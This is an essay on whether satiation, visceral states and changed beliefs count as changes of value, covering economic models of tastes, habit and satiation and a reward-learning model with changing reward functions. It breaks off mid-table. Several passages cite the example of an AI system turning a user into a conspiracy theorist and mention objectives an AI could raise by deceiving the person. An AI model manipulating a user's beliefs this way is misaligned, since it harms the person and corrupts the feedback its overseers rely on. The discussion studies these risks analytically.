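# Whether satiation, visceral states and changed beliefs count as changes of value

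## The question and the terms it needs

Someone who wanted breakfast at eight, and ate it, does not want a second breakfast at nine. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether a shift like this is a change in what the person values or only in the circumstances in which the same values apply. Economists tend to frame the question in terms of tastes, and philosophers in terms of preferences or desires. AI researchers, who took it up later, ask whether the person's reward function has changed.

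Two other cases belong with the breakfast example. In the first, a woman who decided before labour to do without an anaesthetic asks for one once the pain begins. *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (Christensen-Szalanski, 1984) examines women's decisions during childbirth. In the second, a drinker picks up a glass he thinks holds gin, learns that it holds petrol, and puts it down.

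The cause was different in each case. The eater's appetite fell because of satiation, which is the drop in someone's desire for more of a thing after having had some of it. Labour pain is a visceral factor, meaning a bodily drive, emotion, pain or craving that pushes a person towards particular actions while it lasts. The drinker felt no physical change but learned something new. All three people reversed a choice, but it is much less clear that any of them underwent a value change, meaning a change in what they ultimately care about.

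### Preferences and what they rest on

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Decision theorists write A ≻ B when a person wants A more than B, A ~ B when they want the two equally, and A ≽ B when they want A at least as much as B. If the rankings are orderly enough (for instance, if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a utility function can represent them by assigning each option a number, so that U(A) ≥ U(B) exactly when A ≽ B. This notation doesn't record where a ranking came from. At nine o'clock the eater prefers no eggs to eggs, and this would be written the same way if he had become a vegan in the meantime.

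According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely agreed that people decide in pursuit of pleasure until Irving Fisher in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909 criticised the idea of utility as a measurable quantity of pleasure. On the older view, the breakfast case hardly raises a problem, since the eater wants pleasure at both hours and the eggs give less of it at nine. If preference is the basic notion instead, that explanation is no longer automatically available.

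How much there is to find out also depends on what a preference is. Many economists have treated talk of preferences as shorthand for behaviour, so that strictly preferring A to B means never choosing B when A is available. In their philosophical introduction *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli defend the rival view that preferences are mental states that cause choices. If they are right, two people can reverse the same choice for different reasons, and it makes sense to ask what each person's reason was.

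Economists use "taste" to mean the lasting part of a person's preferences, as opposed to prices, income, information and circumstances. Hardly anyone disputes that someone who buys less coffee after the price doubles still has the same taste for coffee. People disagree about whether a full stomach, like a higher price, changes what someone chooses without changing their tastes.

Philosophers make a related distinction between fundamental and derived preferences. A person holds a fundamental preference for its own sake, and derived preferences follow from fundamental ones together with beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of holding a lottery ticket in each hand. You are indifferent between them until you learn that the left one has won, and then you strongly prefer it, though you wanted a winning ticket all along. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List 2012) describes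 the standard theory as one in which fundamental preferences over fully specified outcomes stay fixed, and only derived preferences over actions can change, in response to new information.

The drinker fits that theory well. Suppose drinking gin has a utility of 10 for him, drinking petrol −1,000, and leaving the glass alone 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. While he is 99.9 per cent sure the glass holds gin, drinking has an expected utility of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9, so he drinks. Once he is 99 per cent sure it holds petrol, the figure drops to about −990, so he leaves it alone. His choice has reversed, although the three utilities have not changed.

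The breakfast case is harder to explain with the theory, because the eater has learned nothing important about eggs. Either his ranking of outcomes has changed, or "eating eggs" was too coarse a description of the outcome and he always ranked eating eggs when hungry above eating eggs when full. On the second reading, he has a conditional preference, which is a preference about what should happen if a stated condition holds. He prefers to have a meal if he is hungry and no meal otherwise.

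The line between fundamental and derived preferences is also less clear than it looks in the lottery ticket example. Strohmaier and Messerli mention a citizen who prefers democracy to authoritarian rule both for its own sake and because she believes democracies are better at fighting corruption. Her preference seems to be of both kinds, unless she has two preferences with the same content. The philosopher Richard Bradley, whom they discuss, doubts that any preference is independent of belief. He says that even liking chocolate ice cream more than strawberry depends on what one believes. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that new information can change a fundamental preference, but they deny that every preference rests on other preferences. If it did, the chain of reasons would have to either go on forever, which a finite brain could not store, or form a circle, which would justify nothing. I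 find this argument fair, but it shows only that some preferences are fundamental and doesn't help identify them.

### A model with more than one reward function

The same question arises in AI research because engineers commonly train systems to serve a person by maximising a single, unchanging reward function. This function gives a number to each situation, action and outcome to represent how good it is by that person's standards. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) dropped the assumption that this function never changes.

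They began from the Markov decision process, or MDP, the usual mathematical model of decisions that follow one another. An MDP has four parts: a set of states (the facts at a moment on which the reward may depend), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and ending up in s′. The task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected sum of rewards over a given number of steps. Their extension, the Dynamic Reward MDP or DR-MDP, has five parts:

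- S, a set of states.
- Θ, a set of cognitive states. Each one, written θ, takes in everything inside the person that affects how they rate an outcome, including values, beliefs and emotions.
- A, a set of actions, which in this setting are the AI system's.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action.
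- A family of reward functions R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), one for each θ.

Under the transition rule, the system's action at one step can affect the person's cognitive state at the next. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, so the same event can have different values under R_θ(s, a, s′) and R_θ′(s, a, s′). An ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with a single θ.

This model can represent eating breakfast in two ways. Suppose a plate of eggs is worth 10 to the eater when he is hungry and −5 when he is full. If the state s includes hunger, a single reward function assigns both values, and eating moves him from the hungry state to the full one. If s includes only facts about the kitchen and the time, and θ includes appetite, there are two reward functions, and eating replaces one with the other.

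Both modellers predict that he will eat at eight and refuse at nine, but they disagree about how he values the nine o'clock plate at eight. In the first model, a plate served to him when he is full is worth −5, whether it is evaluated at eight or at nine. In the second, the hungry reward function gives the nine o'clock plate 10 as well, because the two servings differ in s only by time. An assistant that went on maximising that function would cook twice.

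Carroll and colleagues consider the option of always copying the first modeller, moving the whole of θ into the state so that a single reward function never changes, and object that this settles little. On the most natural reading, the enlarged model scores each moment by the person's cognitive state at that moment, which is already a controversial objective for an AI system. On any other reading, it remains unclear whose evaluation should count. The natural reading seems harmless for breakfast, but a good deal worse for one of their own examples, in which an AI system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist and he is then glad of the conspiracy material. People have views about what should happen to them in states of mind they are not now in, and a separate θ allows a modeller to represent those views.

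### Rewards as a learning method finds them

All this takes the reward functions as given. In practice, engineers have to estimate them from a person's choices, ratings or other feedback, which is called reward learning. Carroll and colleagues use this procedure to define reward functions, though they call the definition informal. A person's reward function in cognitive state θ is whatever the best reward-learning method now available outputs when someone uses it to learn how the person would currently evaluate any given transition. The first consequence is that reward functions change, since the method would be unlikely to return the same numbers for one person on two occasions 80 years apart.

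It also makes them change between eight and nine in the morning. Most reward-learning methods assume that people are "Boltzmann-rational": they choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially in the difference in reward. For two options the rule is

P(eggs) = exp(R(eggs)) / [exp(R(eggs)) + exp(R(nothing))].

If our eater accepts eggs on 95 mornings out of 100 at eight o'clock, the rule puts the reward for eggs above the reward for eating nothing by ln(95/5), or about 2.9. If he accepts them on 5 mornings out of 100 at nine, the rule puts it 2.9 below. Unless the method's inputs include how full he is, it can only attribute the difference to a change in reward.

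The methods also generally assume that people have full information. The drinker's glass held petrol throughout, so his first choice counts as evidence that he likes petrol and his second as evidence that he has stopped liking it. Carroll and colleagues list similar misreadings that others have pointed out: a weak chess player seems to be trying to lose, and people who click on clickbait seem to prefer it. This is why they speak of cognitive states where others would speak of preferences. They accept that a full man's aversion to food could be called an "instantaneous preference", but they think the wider term is more honest because it lets readers decide where to draw the boundaries between values, beliefs and visceral factors.

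In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues discuss whether changes in hunger, satiation and belief should count as changes of reward. Their formalism does not settle the question. It counts such changes as reward change unless the best current method can separate them from the reward function. They think visceral factors, beliefs and satiation should generally not count, but they are firmer about some cases than others. They find it "strange" to speak of a new reward function when a person's preferences over an AI system's behaviour have shifted only because of a new belief about the world. They say only that it is "debatable" whether the reward function has changed when someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want the assistant to serve it again.

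They add that anyone who declines to count such a factor as reward change must also keep it out of the reward function, which means disentangling it completely from preference. In the case of the second breakfast, a reward function learned from the eater while he was hungry at eight would still assign high reward to eggs at nine. To treat his reward function as unchanged, the model has to represent hunger elsewhere, for instance in the state. On their account, disentangling can also involve a normative stance as well as technical work, because it can require choosing an objective. Someone who models beliefs separately, for example, will probably want an objective that the AI system cannot raise by deceiving the person, perhaps one that scores every event as the person would under correct beliefs.

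They doubt that anyone will fully manage the separation. It would require either a method that could infer what a person really wants from biased and inconsistent feedback, or a person in an ideal frame of mind whose feedback needed no correcting, and they expect neither. So they settle for a notion of reward change that will sometimes combine preferences with whatever is too hard to model, and admit that this is slightly unsatisfying.

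That is a reasonable place to stop when building a model, but it doesn't work as an answer to the question about the eater, because it makes the verdict depend on what current methods can do. If a better method that could allow for appetite came out next year, this morning's breakfast would no longer be a case of reward change, even though nothing about the man or what he ate would be different.

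### The possible answers

One could count all these shifts as changes of value, which is roughly what the informal definition implies when applied with current methods. One could count none of them and attribute every reversal to circumstances or information. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took a very strong version of this position in 1977, when they proposed to explain behaviour without any change of tastes. One could count some and not others, but would then have to explain how a craving or labour pain differs from an empty stomach, and how either differs from a mistake about gin. Or one could argue that there is no sharp line, because appetite, belief and value are too intertwined for every case to have an answer.

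## Keeping tastes fixed and letting circumstances change

The economist Alfred Marshall held that the more someone has of a thing, the less they gain from an extra unit of it, but he noticed that music seems to break this rule. The more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall did not consider this a real exception, because his rule assumed that the man's character and tastes stayed the same. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) discussed the same case and argued that the man's tastes need not have changed. If they are right about music, a similar argument might work for breakfast, labour pain and the glass of petrol, which would give us a general reason not to count any of them as a change of value.

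The Latin title of Stigler and Becker's paper means that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take this as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be one of taste. Stigler and Becker preferred to read it as meaning that nobody argues over tastes because, like the Rocky Mountains, they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

### Music, heroin and consumption capital

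In the older theory of the consumer, households get utility from the goods they buy. In Stigler and Becker's version, they get it from "commodities", which they produce from market goods, their own time, skills and other inputs. Nobody sells these commodities, so they have no market price, but they do have a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit.

Music appreciation is one such commodity. A person maximises U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is all other commodities. M depends on the time spent listening, t, and on music capital, S, the training and experience that help someone enjoy music. (Their general name for such a stock is consumption capital.) Listening adds to S. With a higher S, each hour produces more appreciation, so the shadow price of appreciation falls and the person consumes more of it. The function U stays the same throughout.

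Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week. Spending t of them on music gives her M = t × S units of appreciation, where S is her appreciation per hour, and each remaining hour gives her one unit of Z. Let her utility be U = 4√M + Z. At first S = 1, and her best week includes four hours of music, which give her 4 units of appreciation. Some years later S = 2, and her best week includes eight hours of music, which give her 16 units. On Stigler and Becker's account, she wanted appreciation just as much before and listens more now because each unit takes less time, though her friends would say that she has come to love music.

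With a higher S, she could have had the same appreciation in less time. She listens for longer only because her demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning that a one per cent fall in its price raises the amount she wants by more than one per cent. Stigler and Becker expect this to surprise many readers. Their listener also looks ahead. An hour of music today builds capital that will save her time later, and they subtract the value of that saving from today's shadow price. The saving shrinks as she has fewer years left to benefit from it, so they expect the pull of music to be stronger in youth than in old age.

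For heroin, Stigler and Becker reverse one sign, so that taking the drug runs down a stock of "euphoric capital" and later doses produce less euphoria. Let E = h × S, where E is euphoria, h is the number of doses and S is the stock. Suppose a user has ten units of money, a dose costs one unit, and U = Z − 4/E, where Z is his spending on other goods. While S = 1, his best choice is two doses, which give 2 units of euphoria. Once S has fallen to ¼, his best choice is four doses, which give only 1 unit, although his utility function has not changed. Stigler and Becker argue that use grows because the demand for euphoria was inelastic in the first place, which reverses the common view that addiction makes users insensitive to price.

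They add that a person who foresees all this may never start, and that a user who foresaw it and went ahead is better off than if somebody had stopped him. Jacobs reports in *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (2016) that Winston, Schelling and Akerlof objected that addicts are in permanent conflict between their short-term and long-term interests, and that some enter clinics to escape it. Becker replied in 1992 that an addict may have made the best choice available at the time, without knowing how much one more dose would deepen the addiction, and regret it afterwards. This reply keeps tastes fixed by attributing the regret to what the addict didn't know.

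Stigler and Becker's model already includes information as an input. They remark that berries are not food to someone who doesn't know whether they are poisonous. An advertisement can lower the shadow price of a commodity by making a household believe, correctly or not, that a product yields more of it. In these terms, the man with the glass of petrol wanted the same thing from his drink before and after he learned what it was. Stigler and Becker don't discuss hunger, but their model could easily treat appetite as an input that combines with eggs to produce the enjoyment of a meal and is used up by eating.

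Habit and fashion can be explained the same way. When a country modernises, the old may cling to their customs more than the young do, even if both have the same preferences, because the old have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ways. Fashionable clothes bring less social distinction as other people catch up, so even someone with a constant desire for distinction has to keep buying new ones.

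### A claim about tastes or a rule for economists

The claim that people's tastes are stable is easy to confuse with the claim that economists explain more by assuming they are. Stigler and Becker use language that suits both. Their comparison of tastes to the Rocky Mountains fits the first claim, as does their remark that the thesis is "an assertion about the world" and therefore not open to direct proof.

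However, they appeal only to the second when they explain how to choose between their view and the usual one. They say the choice must rest on "comparative analytical productivities", meaning which approach gives more useful results. They describe their central task as establishing that "one may usefully treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people". By the end they call their own hypothesis "trivial", since it merely asserts that economists should apply standard economic logic as extensively as possible.

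They adopt the rule as a discipline, because an economist can attribute a change in behaviour to a change in tastes whenever the analysis gets difficult, and doing so abandons the explanation. Tastes bring "endless degrees of freedom", whereas explanations based on price and income have to be consistent with known results, such as that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Explanations of this kind also yield predictions, such as that a tax should reduce addicts' use of a harmfully addictive good only a little, but their use of a beneficially addictive one a good deal.

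This is a reasonable argument for the rule, but the rule could be good even if tastes do change. A doctor may do well to look for a physical cause whenever a patient's mood changes, but that doesn't mean every change of mood has one. Someone asking whether the eater's values changed between eight and nine can follow Stigler and Becker's advice to look for other explanations first. To conclude that the values did not change, they would also need a reason to think that finding such an explanation rules out a change of value.

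### A variable can always be added

That reason is hard to supply, because the search for another explanation cannot fail. As Jacobs describes it, an economist who sees behaviour change looks for something else that changed over the same period and puts it into the utility function, which is then stable again. If nothing suitable turns up, the economist can still suppose that some unobserved factor changed. Jacobs gives the human capital in Stigler and Becker's paper as a prime example of such a factor.

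A change in taste could also explain the music example. Suppose S had stayed at 1 and the woman's taste for appreciation had grown, so that her utility function went from 4√M + Z to about 5.66√M + Z. She would still have gone from four hours to eight, since 4√(2t) is about 5.66√t. We could not tell from her hours alone whether S or her taste had changed. Stigler and Becker also state their analysis another way, in which exposure raises the marginal utility of time spent on music. They insist that tastes are unchanged on that wording too, but it is close to what Marshall would have said.

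Tyler Cowen objected in 1989, as Jacobs quotes him, that he saw no radical difference between supposing that listening to music changes how well it relaxes the listener and supposing that it changes the taste for music. Joel Sobel added in 2005 that the modeller can freely choose the level of human capital, the form of the production functions and even what the commodities are. Jacobs concludes that the pure version of the approach is practically irrefutable, and so no advance on saying that preferences change arbitrarily.

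Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this result for their Dynamic Reward MDP, a model in which a person's reward function depends on a cognitive state θ that an AI system can influence. Let a trajectory ξ be the full record of states, cognitive states and actions, and let U(ξ) be any rule that scores trajectories. They show in Theorem 2 that for every such rule there is an ordinary MDP with a single fixed reward function and exactly the same optimal policies.

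The proof is a recipe for building that MDP. First, replace the state at each step with the whole history so far:

ṡₜ = (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, sₜ, θₜ).

The new transition rule adds the latest action, state and cognitive state to the end of this list. The new reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it equals U(ξ). This final reward can be computed from the state because the state now includes the history. The total reward for each trajectory ξ is therefore U(ξ), so the same policies are optimal under the new reward and under U.

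In the breakfast example, a plate of eggs is worth 10 to the eater when he is hungry and −5 when he is full, and no eggs is worth 0. An assistant decides at eight and again at nine whether to serve him a plate. One rule scores each plate by his rating when he gets it, so serving once scores 10 and serving twice scores 5. Another rule scores both plates by his rating when hungry, so serving once scores 10 and serving twice scores 20. An assistant following the first rule serves one plate, and an assistant following the second serves two. The recipe turns each rule into an MDP whose reward function never changes.

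One fixed function could be fitted equally well to the life of the man whom an AI system turned into a conspiracy theorist, or to that of a religious convert. Such a fit could be evidence that a person's values had stayed the same only if it were harder to achieve when values had changed. Theorem 2 shows that it is no harder for models that may use the whole history. Carroll and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that rewriting the problem this way does not help anyone decide what U(ξ) should be.

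None of this favours the opposite view, because "her tastes changed" also fits any behaviour. Jacobs says that Michael and Becker had already given this as a reason to avoid that explanation in 1973. A defender of fixed tastes can reply by accepting that the added variable must be measurable separately from the behaviour it explains, and must predict something that people didn't already know.

Some of the variables in this section can be measured independently of the choices they are meant to explain. An investigator can record the time since a man's last meal before offering him food, and it should predict how he responds to toast as well as to eggs. Music capital is a mixed case. Stigler and Becker tie it to past listening and education, which an investigator could record. One could also test how well a listener follows a fugue, and whether lessons that improve this lead her to listen more.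 Euphoric capital would fail this test if the only evidence for it were rising doses, though measuring the effect of each dose directly would help.

They suggest that when it is unclear whether an addiction is harmful or beneficial, an economist can use the elasticity of demand to find out. That may be a sensible way to classify addictions, but an economist who does this can't then count the same elasticity as a successful prediction about price.

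In a habit-formation model, past consumption builds up a habit stock, and the larger the stock, the less utility a person gets from a given amount of present consumption. In one common version, utility depends on present consumption minus the habit stock. Robert Pollak wrote in 1970 that a fundamental assumption of such a model is that people ignore how today's purchases will affect their future preferences. Stigler and Becker's listener does consider this effect, because her shadow price includes the future savings. If Pollak is right about people, real listeners don't make this calculation.

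Jacobs reports that Frans Spinnewyn showed in 1981 that the Stigler–Becker approach is equivalent to a model of habit formation in which people look ahead. Redefining prices and initial wealth turns such a model into one where past consumption no longer enters utility directly. The evidence Jacobs cites on whether people look ahead is divided. Pashardes found forward-looking behaviour in British consumption data, while Muellbauer found signs of short-sightedness in American data. We can learn about consumers' foresight from such evidence, but not whether a habit is part of their tastes or their circumstances, because the forward-looking model can be written both ways.

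A variable that can be measured and predicts behavior gives the defender of fixed tastes a real explanation, but it doesn't settle whether the person's values changed, because changes of value have causes too. Ten years in a monastery might predict very well how much of his money a man gives away. But nobody would conclude that he had always cared just as much about poverty and that the monastery had only made it easier to act on that concern.

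### Causes and objects of preference

The mistake in the monk's case was to treat a cause of his preferences as one of the things he has preferences about. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, found the same mistake in welfare economics. His distinction between causes and objects of preference applies to any attempt to keep a utility function fixed by adding variables to it, though he wasn't writing about Stigler and Becker.

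The objects of preference are the alternatives a person ranks. The causes explain why the person ranks them as they do. Broome writes U(x; φ), with the objects x before the semicolon and the causes φ after it. His first example is someone whose preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on their age, t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

At 20 this person gives comfort a weight of 0.2, and at 80 a weight of 0.8. Suppose they have 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement at both ages. With natural logarithms, U rises from about 3.77 to about 4.01. It would be a mistake to infer that they like being old. Multiplying the function by 100/t gives

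V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which ranks every combination of comfort and excitement just as U does at each age. V falls over the same period from about 18.85 to about 5.02. Both functions represent the person's preferences about comfort and excitement correctly, and neither contains any information about their preferences about age.

Broome accepts that the same thing can be both a cause and an object of preference. Suppose comfort is addictive, so that the weight you give it depends on how much you already have. When you have 60 units of comfort, you prefer 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to the reverse. When you have 40 units, you prefer 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. If the comfort you have and the comfort you are considering are merged into one variable, U and V become two functions that rank the combinations differently. Broome thinks there is no good reason to treat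 either as a measure of how well off you are.

He found a published case in a 1978 paper on addiction by Menahem Yaari. In Broome's simplified version, a woman drinks whisky and eats bread at two times, and her utility at the second is U₂ = w₁w₂ + b₂. Here w₁ is the whisky she drank earlier, and w₂ and b₂ are the whisky and bread she has now. More whisky earlier raises U₂. Yaari assumed that a sequence of consumption is better for her if it raises one of her utility functions and lowers none, so he would have to count the earlier whisky as a benefit. But dividing by w₁ gives w₂ + b₂/w₁, which represents the same preferences at the second time and falls as w₁ rises. She may have no view at all about how much she drank before. (Broome notes that Yaari was evidently aware of the mistake and avoided it in a later paper.)

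In the music example, Stigler and Becker's listener gets a total utility of 14 in her best week as a novice and 18 in her best week years later. On their account, both numbers come from the same function, so she is better off, and even as a novice she had some reason to want the training. If her taste changed instead, the numbers come from two different functions and can't be compared. The two accounts give the same hours but differ on whether the novice, by her own standards, would gain anything from becoming an enthusiast. That depends on what the novice cares about, which an economist can't establish by choosing a notation.

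The breakfast can be treated in the same way. Putting hunger before the semicolon gives the eater a conditional preference, which he already holds at eight, for a meal only if he is hungry. Most people plausibly have such a preference, so the fixed-taste account is much more convincing for breakfast than for the monk. But the account depends on what the eater prefers at eight, which Stigler and Becker's method takes for granted.

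### Welfare when tastes vary

If tastes never changed, one utility function would be enough to judge how a person's life was going at any time. Harsanyi (1953) dropped that assumption in *Welfare economics of variable tastes*. In a passage that Jacobs quotes, he argued that a community must divide its resources between satisfying people's wants and changing those wants. It must repeatedly decide whether consumers would benefit more from having their present tastes satisfied or from an education that altered their "irrational likes and dislikes". Critics, especially Marxist writers, objected that the idea would let interest groups manipulate people, and Jacobs calls it probably naive.

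Even without the worry about manipulation, the proposal needs a way to compare someone whose old tastes are satisfied with the same person after their tastes have changed. Harsanyi attempts this in his later work, and Broome reconstructs the attempt. Preferences have causes, and anyone subject to the same causes would have the same preferences. If φ lists all these causes, a single function u(x; φ) describes everyone's preferences. Serge-Christophe Kolm stated that if we include whatever makes two people's preferences differ in the object of those preferences, the preferences become identical. Stigler and Becker, who treated tastes as stable over time and similar between people, needed much the same step.

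Broome answers that the single function u(x; φ) represents many rankings, one for each φ, and gives no way to compare them. He himself, for example, prefers an academic's life, with an academic's character and pay, to that of a financial adviser, because he values knowledge. He knows that as a financial adviser he would value it less and would probably prefer the adviser's life. He and the adviser he would have been still have no common ranking, since each ranks the two lives by his own values. Broome calls it a fantasy to think, as Kolm seems to, that considering a cause of one's preferences removes one from its influence.

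Jon Elster worried about people whose wants shrink to fit what they can get. Jacobs cites Elster's 1982 warning that when this happens unconsciously it endangers freedom, because people resign themselves to goals that are easy to reach. Jacobs asks whether a poor man's rejection of material things is really his own if it would disappear once he had money. In Stigler and Becker's terms, one might say that the man has found a way to produce contentment with fewer resources, and count this as a gain. Elster objects that he may also have lost autonomy. A defender of Stigler and Becker could add autonomy to the list of commodities, but would then have to say how much of it the man would give up for contentment, and his answer may have been different before he adapted.

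### Choosing which cognitive state judges

The same difficulty comes up for anyone who designs an AI system to serve a person whose cognitive state changes. Moving θ into the state, which Carroll and colleagues think settles little, does not remove it. The reward for a single step then has the form

R(sₜ, θₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁).

The formula contains two cognitive states, one from before the action and one from after it, and the value of the step may depend on which is used. When the assistant serves eggs at eight, the eater begins the step hungry and ends it full. If appetite belongs to θ, he rates the plate at 10 in the first state and at −5 in the second, but the designer has to enter one number.

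The natural reading is to evaluate by θₜ, the person's cognitive state at time t, but Carroll and colleagues call it arbitrary to ignore θₜ₊₁, the state one step later. They describe seven other objectives and think most of them give an AI system better incentives. It might also be right to evaluate by a cognitive state that the person is in at neither time, such as the conspiracy theorist's state before the AI system changed him. An MDP with θ in its state can include a reward function that gives weight to his earlier view, but the designer must first decide that it should.

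## Satiation

Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, argues that the causes of satiation are largely not physiological, although most people would blame a full stomach for the eater's loss of interest in eggs, which makes the loss sound like a circumstance. Liking for a food can fall within a couple of minutes of eating it, too soon for digestion to be responsible. The size of the fall has little to do with how many calories the food contained. People who are too full to finish their main course still salivate when dessert arrives.

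Psychologists study this last effect, which they call sensory-specific satiety, by having people taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they choose to stop, and then rate them all again. Ratings drop most for the food they ate, and the drop extends to other foods that share its flavour, texture, shape or smell. Memory and attention also affect satiation. Redden cites evidence that people with amnesia satiate less and that imagining eating a food can reduce the appetite for it. In his own experiment, people eating the same assortment of jellybeans satiated more slowly when the labels named each flavour than when every label was just "jellybean".

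Satiation usually wears off, though at very different speeds. People who ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks showed no satiation. Others who heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times had hardly recovered three weeks later.

This makes it harder to decide where a model should put appetite. An engineer could record the contents of the eater's stomach as part of the state s. The eater's memory of breakfast and his boredom with its flavour are inside his head, so they would naturally belong to the cognitive state θ, though that alone doesn't make them values.

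### A model of satiation and recovery

In the standard economic model of choice over time, the discounted utility model, a helping of size x has utility v(x) however much the person has just eaten. Baucells and Sarin changed this in *Satiation in Discounted Utility* by measuring the utility of a helping as an increase from the level of satiation already reached. As Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, write it, someone whose satiation level is y gets

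v(y + x) − v(y)

from a helping x, and starts the next period at a satiation level of γ(y + x). The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction that carries over.

Suppose v is the square root, each helping is 4 units, half of y + x carries over, and the person starts with y = 0.

| Helping | y beforehand | √(y + 4) − √y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2.00 |
| Second | 2 | 1.04 |
| Third | 3 | 0.91 |
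| Fourth, in the next period | 3.5 | 0.87 |
| Fourth, after five further periods without any | 0.11 | 1.70 |

The function v never changes. Utility drops because each helping starts further along the same curve, where it is flatter, and recovers because y decays.

Baucells and Sarin chose this form because it gives sensible results over short intervals. Eating two slices of cake now should be worth about the same as eating one now and another a few seconds later. If each slice is 4 units, the discounted utility model gives √8, or 2.83, for eating both at once and √4 + √4, or 4, for eating them seconds apart. In the satiation model, none of the satiation from the first slice has worn off after a few seconds, so the second slice adds only √8 − √4, or 0.83, and the total is 2.83 either way.

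However, satiation alone cannot explain a refusal in this model. Since v always rises, another plate of eggs is always worth something. The eater turns it down at nine only if some drawback of eating it, such as the time it takes, outweighs the little he would gain.

In the model, people also have a reason to plan around their own satiation, which *Everything in Moderation* calls a de-satiation motive. In one of Baucells and Sarin's examples, which also includes a slight tendency to form habits, a person chooses between goods A and B ten times. If they take whichever is better at that moment, they choose A every time and get a total of 3.91. The best plan yields 4.16. In that plan, they take B in the second period, although B is worth 0.29 then and A is worth 0.42, because the break from A raises its value in the third period from 0.39 to 0.54. People do something similar when they eat a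 light lunch before going to a good restaurant.

### Why habit is harder to dismiss

Baucells and Sarin add a second variable, r, for the level of consumption a person is used to. The utility of a helping becomes

v(y + x − r) − v(y),

and the two variables change as follows:

- next r = αx + (1 − α)r
- next y = γ(y + x − r)

The number α sets how quickly the person gets used to a new level of consumption. Consumption can now fall below the level they are used to, so v must also be defined for negative amounts. In Baucells and Sarin's numerical examples, a shortfall hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal surplus pleases, so v(4) is 2 and v(−4) is −4.5.

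Setting γ to 0 keeps y at 0 and isolates the effect of habit. With α at one half, three helpings of 4 units now yield 2.00, 1.41 and 1.00. This decline looks much like satiation, but skipping a helping has a different effect. In the satiation model, skipping the third helping gives 0, so having it is worth 0.91. In the habit model, r has reached 3 by then, so skipping the third helping gives −3.90 and having it is worth 4.90, compared with 2.00 for the first. Satiation and habit both make people enjoy a thing less, but satiation makes them want it less and habit makes them want it more.

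Baucells and Sarin also expect satiation to dominate over short intervals and habit over long ones. They list food, sleep and social relationships among the "basic goods" that people habituate to only a little, so the second breakfast is close to a pure case of satiation. A habit would also fade if the person stopped consuming the good, since r falls when x is 0, but going without is unpleasant in the meantime.

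Habits can also make similar people different. Baucells and Sarin consider three equally good activities, such as golf, tennis and running, with γ at 0.2. The best plan is to rotate through all three if α is 0.01 or less, to alternate between only two, whichever they are, if α is 0.05, and to stick to one if α is 0.1 or more. People with the same v, α and γ can therefore end up with different sports because of an arbitrary first choice, and each would then be reluctant to swap.

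A week's rest will make a bored golfer keen on golf again, but it won't make her a runner. That difference remains even if, as a defender of fixed tastes can still say, the golfer and the runner have the same utility function and different histories.

### Researchers classify the same facts differently

Baucells and Sarin call satiation and habit "state variables that induce changes in preferences". They also quote Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999), who described habit formation and satiation as the most important "taste change effects". Yet v, α and γ are all fixed in Baucells and Sarin's equations, as Stigler and Becker would want in an account with unchanging tastes.

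These descriptions are compatible because they apply to different rankings. The eater's ranking of eggs against no eggs changes between eight and nine. His ranking of whole days, each with its own sequence of meals, may stay the same throughout. *On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models*, by He, Dyer and Butler, derives a general version of the model from a condition on people's preferences. Someone who always ranks whole sequences as such a model describes will change their mind about the next helping without changing how they rank the sequences.

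Redden, by contrast, would rather describe liking as a current state of desire than as an enduring trait, because it varies so much with recent consumption. He thinks it somewhat inadequate, for example, to call a person who craves chocolate a chocoholic.

In marketing research, Terui and Hasegawa (2013), in *Modeling Preference Change through Brand Satiation*, tested the idea that shoppers' preferences change because they get tired of brands. They used data from an experiment in which 101 students had $2 a week for seven weeks to spend on eight kinds of corn chips. The chips cost a third of their usual price, to encourage the students to eat a lot of them, and the students could keep any money they didn't spend. In the model that fitted best, preferences stayed the same while satiation was low and changed once it passed a threshold. Many students dropped out near the end, so Terui and Hasegawa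 did not test how well the model predicted later purchases.

Terui, Hasegawa and colleagues (2017) did this in *An Integrated Model for Discontinuous Preference Change and Satiation*, using two years of purchases from a shop in Pittsfield, Massachusetts. The data covered 607 households buying soft drinks and 387 buying yogurt. One household bought mainly the shop's own yogurt on its first ten trips and mainly Dannon and Yoplait on its last ten.

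In their model, a shopper can tire of a brand in two ways. During a single trip, each extra pack of a brand is worth less than the one before, which they attribute to satiation under stable preferences. Between trips, the value of the first pack can also change, which they count as a change of preference. Each household has a satiation score. While the score is below a threshold, the household's preferences keep the same direction. Once the score reaches the threshold, its preferences move in a direction that depends partly on the score.

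Terui and colleagues used each model to predict every household's last purchase. The table gives the typical size of the error.

| Model | Soft drinks | Yogurt |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences never change | 3.10 | 6.04 |
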